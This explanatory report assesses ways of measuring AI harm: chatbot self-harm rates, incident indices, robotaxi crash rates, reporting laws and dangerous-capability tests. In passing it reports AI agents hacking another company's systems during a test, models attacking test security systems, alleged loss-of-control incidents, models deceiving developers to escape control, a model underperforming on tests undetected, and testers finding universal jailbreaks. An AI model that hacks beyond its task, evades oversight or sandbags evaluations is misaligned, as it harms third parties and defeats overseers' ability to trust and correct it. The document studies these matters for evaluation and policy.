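In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how many times a year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when people in the United States seek its support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The incident databases contained only a few individual cases, so they built their estimates mostly from figures about ChatGPT.

They first estimated exposure to chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were American. They used web traffic to estimate ChatGPT's market share, and calculated that the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week rose from about 34 million to 243 million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs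 of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to all chatbots throughout both years gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To measure harm, they estimated the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. Based on OpenAI's published test results, they put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after OpenAI updated the model). This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025.

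Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its former value:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.55

The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer is right. In other words, the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method gives a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The unclassifiable share is large mostly because of the penalty for disagreement about direction. Without that penalty, the same inputs would give roughly 82% to mitigating and 14% to escalating. The decimal places mean little because the uncertainty factors are rough guesses.

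The dependence on OpenAI is a bigger concern. The user numbers and the 0.15% go into both harm and exposure, so they largely cancel when harm is divided by exposure. The result then depends mostly on the share of bad responses, which comes from OpenAI's own tests. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore close to a restatement of OpenAI's claim that its newer models do better, extended to every competitor.

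OpenAI cautions that it chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably much too high. The trend could still be right if the models improved about as much in ordinary conversations as in hard ones. OpenAI's estimate that the October update cut unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% gives this some support, since Mengesha and colleagues assume a similar fall of 60%, from 20% to 8%.

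The assumed improvement over the older model, from 60% bad responses to 8%, looks less secure. That is a reduction of 87%, but experts who compared answers to difficult conversations found that the updated GPT-5 gave only 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If bad responses had fallen by 52% from August 2025 onwards, harm per exposure in 2025 would have been about 0.7 times its 2024 level, and the number of harmful conversations would have been about 5 million. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were acceptable.

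An average across all chatbots can also hide worsening harm in one group of users. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that teenagers are drawn to character-based chatbots designed to agree with their users. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. We can infer little about Character.AI from ChatGPT's test results. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

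ChatGPT probably handled these conversations better by the end of 2025. It is much less certain how much better, or whether its competitors also improved.

### Harms without a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three of the other harms they examined, including data breaches at large financial companies caused by AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Verizon's annual breach reports, the number of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while the number across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The figures for large firms may only reflect which organisations contributed data each year. Nobody knows the total number of attacks, because many fail unnoticed.

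Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors are hard to turn into a rate per search. Seven US federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police run most searches, and there is no systematic record of how many. The known wrongful arrests come from lawsuits and news reports, and one civil liberties group's list includes about two a year.

The third harm was investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI began reporting on the role of AI with its 2025 figures, and about 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempted scams are growing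 faster than successful ones, which would make the harm mitigating, but they leave it unclassified because this is a guess.

Rates of deliberate harm, such as cyberattacks and scams, are hard to calculate because the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, and attackers do not report the ones that fail. For accidents, exposure is ordinary use, which some company has usually logged. The missing data on attempts is a serious gap for a public indicator, because incidents of deliberate misuse seem to be growing fastest. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in which malicious actors used AI had increased eightfold since 2022, more than any other type.

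### One ratio for all frontier AI

Insurers want a single figure that shows whether AI as a whole is becoming more or less dangerous to use, and the public might want one too. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say they want an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. They could not find the data to calculate a rate, so they compared how quickly incidents and usage had grown since 2023.

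Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible:

- entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database;
- OpenAI's figures for content it moderated, notices it received under an EU law on online platforms, and suspected child abuse material it reported to a US clearing house;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and for reports to the same clearing house;
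- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, of which they found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) that AI models processed, and business spending on access to AI models. Spending counts twice to balance the measures of consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variations. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures with little or no data for 2023.

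These checks show that the result does not depend on any one source, but not that the sources measure harm. Trout and colleagues concede that the incident index is weak on this point. A banned account may mean that harm was prevented, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. Companies that spend more on detection also find more violations. Token counts can rise without giving people more opportunities to come to harm, because newer models use many more tokens to "reason" before they answer, and Google's figures include the AI it runs on ordinary searches.

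A more basic problem is that the ratio can fall without AI becoming safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and lose their news value, and that this outweighs the effect of increased public attention. If they are right, some of the fall in the ratio reflects less complete recording. An 80% fall in the share of harms recorded would, by itself, reduce the ratio by 80%.

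They could compare incidents and usage at the same company only for OpenAI, and only from 2024 to 2025. Content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. That is far less than 80%, though better detection could be hiding some of the improvement. The ratio is reasonable evidence that incidents have not kept pace with use, but it doesn't show how much safer a typical use has become.

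### Waymo's crashes per mile

The robotaxi company Waymo can calculate crashes per mile because its cars record their mileage, while chatbot researchers lack a comparable denominator. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes involving any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 840 more such crashes.

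Waymo computes these figures itself, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. It counts its own crashes using the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For human drivers it uses police records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That correction matters because a robotaxi company must report minor crashes that many drivers would settle between themselves.

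The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, whose interests differ from Waymo's, has also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes the study. The researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of redundant records and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

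Driverless-car operators must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to cover the whole industry. Reported crashes of automated vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They had to estimate total mileage from an industry association's figures and Waymo's announcements, which gave 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. On those estimates, crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, much more than in the self-harm case, mainly because the crash numbers came from compulsory reports.

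A mile is also an unusually good unit of exposure. Some roads are more dangerous than others, but Waymo can adjust for much of that difference. Chatbot conversations are harder to compare, because one may last a single message or several thousand, and a request for a recipe carries almost none of the risk of a conversation about suicide. The rate of harm per conversation across all topics would fall whenever more people asked for recipes, even if conversations about suicide were no safer.

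### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting could improve counts of other AI harms, as NHTSA's order did for robotaxi crashes. If every developer had to report the same kinds of event to the same office, a larger share of them would be recorded, and that share should change less from year to year. The reporting laws so far are much narrower.

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports these bodies receive. EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

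California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers only developers of frontier models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the main kinds of incident: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also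 report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape control.

Most of the harms in the incident databases fall outside these definitions. A deepfake scam or a wrongful arrest would not normally count, nor would a hack by an AI agent that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when an OpenAI system hacked another organisation. OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

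The public will not see individual reports under SB 53, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. It covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a small number of developers, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to publish the reports.

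These laws have therefore not yet produced an official series of AI incidents. The counts published so far come from companies, journalists and a lawsuit. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Later that month Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its AI systems in at least 80 undisclosed incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

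These numbers differ partly because they count different things. An episode that a company flags for review may turn out to be harmless, and the lawsuit's figure is an allegation. But the differences suggest that a company's choice of what to disclose can change the count by a factor of ten or more, so a legal definition is valuable even if it is narrow.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but turning a yearly total of those reports into a rate would also require matching figures for use, such as the number of hours that AI agents ran with access to the internet. Even then, rates for the rarest harms would be hard to interpret. If a state recorded one catastrophic incident in one year and two in the next, with the same amount of use, the rate would double, but chance could easily explain the difference.

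### Whether people would believe a rate, and remember it

Some rates of harm are much easier to measure than others. Two teams working from the public crash and mileage data should get nearly the same figure for Waymo, but on the question about chatbots and self-harm they could easily choose different surveys or test results, and might disagree about whether harm per exposure fell by a third or by half. They would at least know that they disagreed about harm per exposure, which a raw incident count doesn't measure.

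A rate is less credible than a count in one respect, because AI companies hold most of the data on how much people use their products. A company can make its rate look better by adding harmless uses to the denominator, for example by putting an AI answer at the top of every search page. Waymo's figure is credible because the company must report its crashes by law, publishes the underlying data and has had its results checked by insurers' researchers. The most important input to the self-harm estimate has none of these safeguards. An outside auditor could check that input against a sample of real conversations, if privacy rules allowed it.

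A comparison with something familiar, such as "about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers", is easier to remember and repeat than "0.67 injury crashes per million miles". Chatbots have no such obvious benchmark, because we do not know how often a friend, a web search or an overstretched helpline fails a person in the same state of mind. A complete account would also subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

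One chart can show both a falling rate of harm and a growing total. Each year has a rectangle whose width is exposure and whose height is the share of conversations that go badly, so its area is the total harm. In the self-harm example, the rectangle for 2024 is 4 million conversations wide and 60% high, and the one for 2025 is 12 million wide and 33% high. The second is lower but has a larger area, which shows that each conversation became safer while the number of harmful ones grew. Because the absolute figures rest on unusually difficult test conversations, a public version should show changes relative to 2024 rather than millions of cases, and give a range for the height. Its title should say that the rate fell and the total grew, since many readers will read only the title.

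## Published results of dangerous-capability tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. They are the main attempt to give early warning of events such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, which incident counts and rates would reflect only after the harm had begun. Developers publish many of the results in "system cards", the long safety documents that accompany new models. Government institutes and specialist testing firms publish others.

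### From a threat to a score

Testers start with a threat, such as a person with no scientific training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Testing the threat directly would be a disaster if it succeeded, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar skills. They decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work and whether its safeguards stay on. They then compare its score with that of human experts, or of people working without the model. Someone then has to judge what the comparison implies about the original threat.

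The amount of effort testers allow can change a score a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows that testers score repeated attempts differently. OpenAI has counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, averages the results of single attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time. Both methods are defensible, since some attackers can keep trying and others will be caught after one failure, but the resulting percentages are not comparable.

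The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions with known answers. It measures what a model knows, but not whether anyone could use that knowledge.

To simulate a cyberattack, testers build a "cyber range", the computer network of an imaginary organisation, and tell the model to break in. The model has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over many steps, though usually nobody defends the network.

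A controlled uplift trial measures people instead. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the internet, and set both groups the same task. They often express uplift as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of one means that the model made no difference to the people using it, however well it scores by itself.

Testers also examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a version of the test with traps, gave models the hardest tasks, and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of these tests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The result is encouraging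 for this particular behaviour, but OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Biology: an exam and a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, random guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

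In results published in April 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test, even on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. The experts' low score is partly due to strict marking and the deliberate choice of problems that are hard to look up. It does not measure how often virologists succeed in a laboratory, where they can examine the sample, ask a colleague or try again.

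A model may know more than an expert without making a beginner more capable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this with computer-based tasks from the Virology Capabilities Test and seven other biology task sets. Novices with access to models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Those with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results, and about nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks, usually one each.

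*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much less dramatic result from a laboratory trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together stand in for the practical work of producing a virus.

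About four people with models (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but even that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

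Models outscored most virologists on an exam and made novices four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. These results are compatible because an exam question gives the model a complete and accurate description of the problem. A novice in the laboratory may not notice a problem, may describe it badly, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. Novices also use models poorly, as models working alone often did better in the computer-based study than the novices using them.

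Some of the disagreement also comes from arithmetic. If a job has five independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raised the chance at each step to 70%, about 17% of novices would finish, roughly twice as many. But in a trial with about 76 people in each group, that would mean roughly 13 successes instead of six, too small a difference to establish statistically. The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence against a huge uplift from those models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

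The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, and several newer generations have replaced the models its participants used. The most realistic biological evidence is thus the slowest to collect. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has the manual skills the novices lacked and may need only the specialist knowledge that the exam measures, so the exam could better indicate how much a model would help that person.

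### Hacking: a trend and three simulated networks

Hacking takes place on a computer, so the test is much closer to the real activity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time horizon to hacking tasks, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results marked a new, faster trend.

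The February estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest horizons are much less certain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

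The cyber ranges are harder. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A second range, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial site. A third, "Zero Energy", simulates a company doing sensitive research and is much better protected. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the first results from it on 1 December. The table shows how many attempts ended in a complete takeover. A dash means these AISI reports give no result.

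| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in three of only ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six successes between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, makes a real improvement more likely. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and the two Astra models released in the autumn.

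AISI deliberately left an attack route in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons not to read the result as a forecast of real break-ins. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. However, AISI calls the result a lower bound, because passing a test does not show how much further a model could go.

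*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, which suggests that strong defences still made a difference.

Outsiders can struggle to interpret such scores, as the debate over whether Mythos Preview deserved the alarm it caused in April showed. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that part of the disagreement came from confusion over names. Some published scores belonged to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others to the stronger version that Anthropic released in April. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between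 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Epoch built an index from about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch could not establish a similar leap in finding new flaws, because no suitable benchmark could still measure improvement. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had disclosed, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model, and people find more flaws when they search more, just as they find more incidents for the AI Incident Database. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily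 checked software, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch seems right to conclude that the model was much better at using flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

### Whether this is only another capability curve

Dangerous-capability tests are themselves measures of capability, so showing their results beside a capability curve could be redundant. For hacking, this is largely true. AISI's hacking horizon uses METR's method, and its doubling time of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks. Epoch's hacking index is a version of its Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly arrives as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, hacking scores will rise whenever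 general capability scores do.

The scores also do not distinguish attack from defence. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) in under three weeks. If defenders use models like these to fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them, hacking scores could rise while successful attacks fall.

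Still, translating general ability into a specific threat has some value. Learning that a model can take over a reasonably protected network without help gives a hospital manager a reason to check the hospital's own, while learning that models have a 27-hour time horizon gives the manager little to act on. On the day AISI published its result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on security, issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Developers also draw conclusions from such tests. OpenAI, for example, has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy.

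Some dangerous-capability evaluations measure more than ability, which is a better answer to the objection. The laboratory trial is the clearest evidence that uplift is not just capability under another name. Models had become very good at virology questions by mid-2025, but the trial found that novices got much less practical benefit than the exam results would suggest.

Results of safeguard tests can also change independently of capability. OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the more capable model was harder to misuse. The size of the improvement is less certain because, according to OpenAI's system card, similar tests used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, which would naturally do worse on them. A refusal rate also overstates how well a model resists misuse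 if attackers can keep trying until one request gets through.

AISI avoids this last problem by recording how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although the testers eventually got past every system's protections. Much like the ozone hole, this measure tracks the condition of a protection rather than the strength of the hazard.

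Even these tests do not show whether a capability will lead to harm. No laboratory trial can show how many people want to make a weapon, and safeguards do not protect against models whose weights anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A strong result on a well-guarded model therefore indicates what will soon be available without dependable safeguards.

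### Worn-out tests and unpublished results

As models improve, benchmarks become saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. A chart of the results would jump from zero to 100% and then stay flat, however much more dangerous later models became.

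A perfect score may instead overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in a web browser's software. OpenAI suspected contamination and built another version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that version the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have memorised some of the older answers, or the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit.

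Replacing outdated tests keeps the results informative but makes them harder to compare over time. In the table of AISI's ranges, no model has a result on both Zero Energy and an older range, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the change since April comes from better models and how much from a different test. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but cannot quantify the difference. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards, because it keeps changing the questions, policies and graders. A test can also change without being renamed. The Virology Capabilities Test had 322 questions at its launch, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full number as 279 and uses only the 107 that need no images.

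A stable series would need overlap between old and new tests. When testers introduce a new test, they could run several old models on it as well as the new one. Epoch's index relies on this kind of overlap, but it can only use published results.

The public does not see all the results of dangerous-capability tests. AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023 but, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a dangerous task could help someone carry it out. But a reader who sees only the published results cannot tell whether they are typical. A developer can choose which of its internal tests to describe, and a testing institute that depends on developers for early access has a reason not to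 embarrass them. Publishing the list of tests in advance and committing to report at least a pass or fail for each would reduce this problem without revealing any methods.

Models can also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, it did so undetected. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

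### Which figure a newspaper could print

Question sets give the most repeatable results. Two teams that gave the same model the same questions, tools and number of attempts should get nearly the same score. Cyber ranges are almost as repeatable, but usually only the institution that built a range can run it. Uplift trials bear most directly on harm but have the widest margins of error. A yearly trial would need many more than 153 people to detect a moderate change.

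Credibility depends heavily on who did the testing. A company may be tempted to exaggerate a dangerous-capability score, unlike most harm figures, because a model too dangerous to release sounds like an impressive product. Critics accused Anthropic of doing this with Mythos Preview. Tests by AISI, a government institute with no product to sell, partly addressed that suspicion. The laboratory trial also had some safeguards. Its researchers registered their plan before participants began work. Two funders, one of them an industry group, had representatives on the trial's advisory board. They had no authority over its design or conduct, but the board had to authorise publication, so they had a say in whether the results came out.

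Press coverage of these results tends to emphasize the wrong number. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) both give the time of the model's single fastest run. Some coverage compared it with the five months AISI needed to build the test, as if people had spent that long trying to break in. Two facts are more important but harder to fit into a headline: the model succeeded every time, and nobody was defending the network.

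An uplift ratio, such as "Beginners are now twice as likely to succeed at dangerous laboratory work with AI," would in principle make a better headline because it is easy to understand and measures something close to risk. But a trial takes months, its margin of error could easily be wider than the change from one year to the next, and the models tested would be out of date by publication.

The best candidate for a public indicator is probably the time that expert testers need to get past a model's safeguards. People already understand this kind of figure from safes, which testing companies rate by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. Readers would understand a statement such as "Testers broke the protections on a leading AI model in six hours, down from nine last year" without explanation, including that a shorter time is worse. The measure would also stay useful as models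 improve, because it has no maximum score.

Nobody yet publishes such a figure in a fixed form every year. To make it comparable, an independent institute would have to test the most widely used models on the same list of forbidden tasks, with teams of similar skill and the same budget. It should report how long testers took to get past the weakest model's safeguards, because attackers can choose which model to use. The testers' skill will be hard to hold constant, since they learn from each year's work and now use AI to help them, so the time could fall even if safeguards didn't weaken. Retesting an old model each year would show how much of any fall came from better testers.

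## Developers' declarations that a model has reached a higher safety level

Leading AI companies decide under their own safety policies whether a model's score on a dangerous-capability test is high enough to act on. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A developer makes a safety-level declaration when it announces that a model has reached, or may have reached, one of these thresholds.

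Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026 another 11 companies had adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the website of the research institute GovAI.

A declaration is appealing as a public signal because it reduces a long system card to one word. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical". How informative that rating is depends on how OpenAI arrived at it and what the company did differently as a result.

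### From a threshold to an announcement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route.

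In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It counts as Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

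Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask human experts to study it more closely. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score alone is not decisive. It then considers whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation.

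At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the company's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to approve it. At both companies, management decides whether to declare a higher level, taking test results into account.

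### "Cannot rule out"

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This approach was more cautious than treating a model as safe until tests proved it dangerous.

A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that safeguards cost C, and that leaving them out would cost L if the model really is over the threshold. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when the probability p that the model is over the threshold satisfies

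p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

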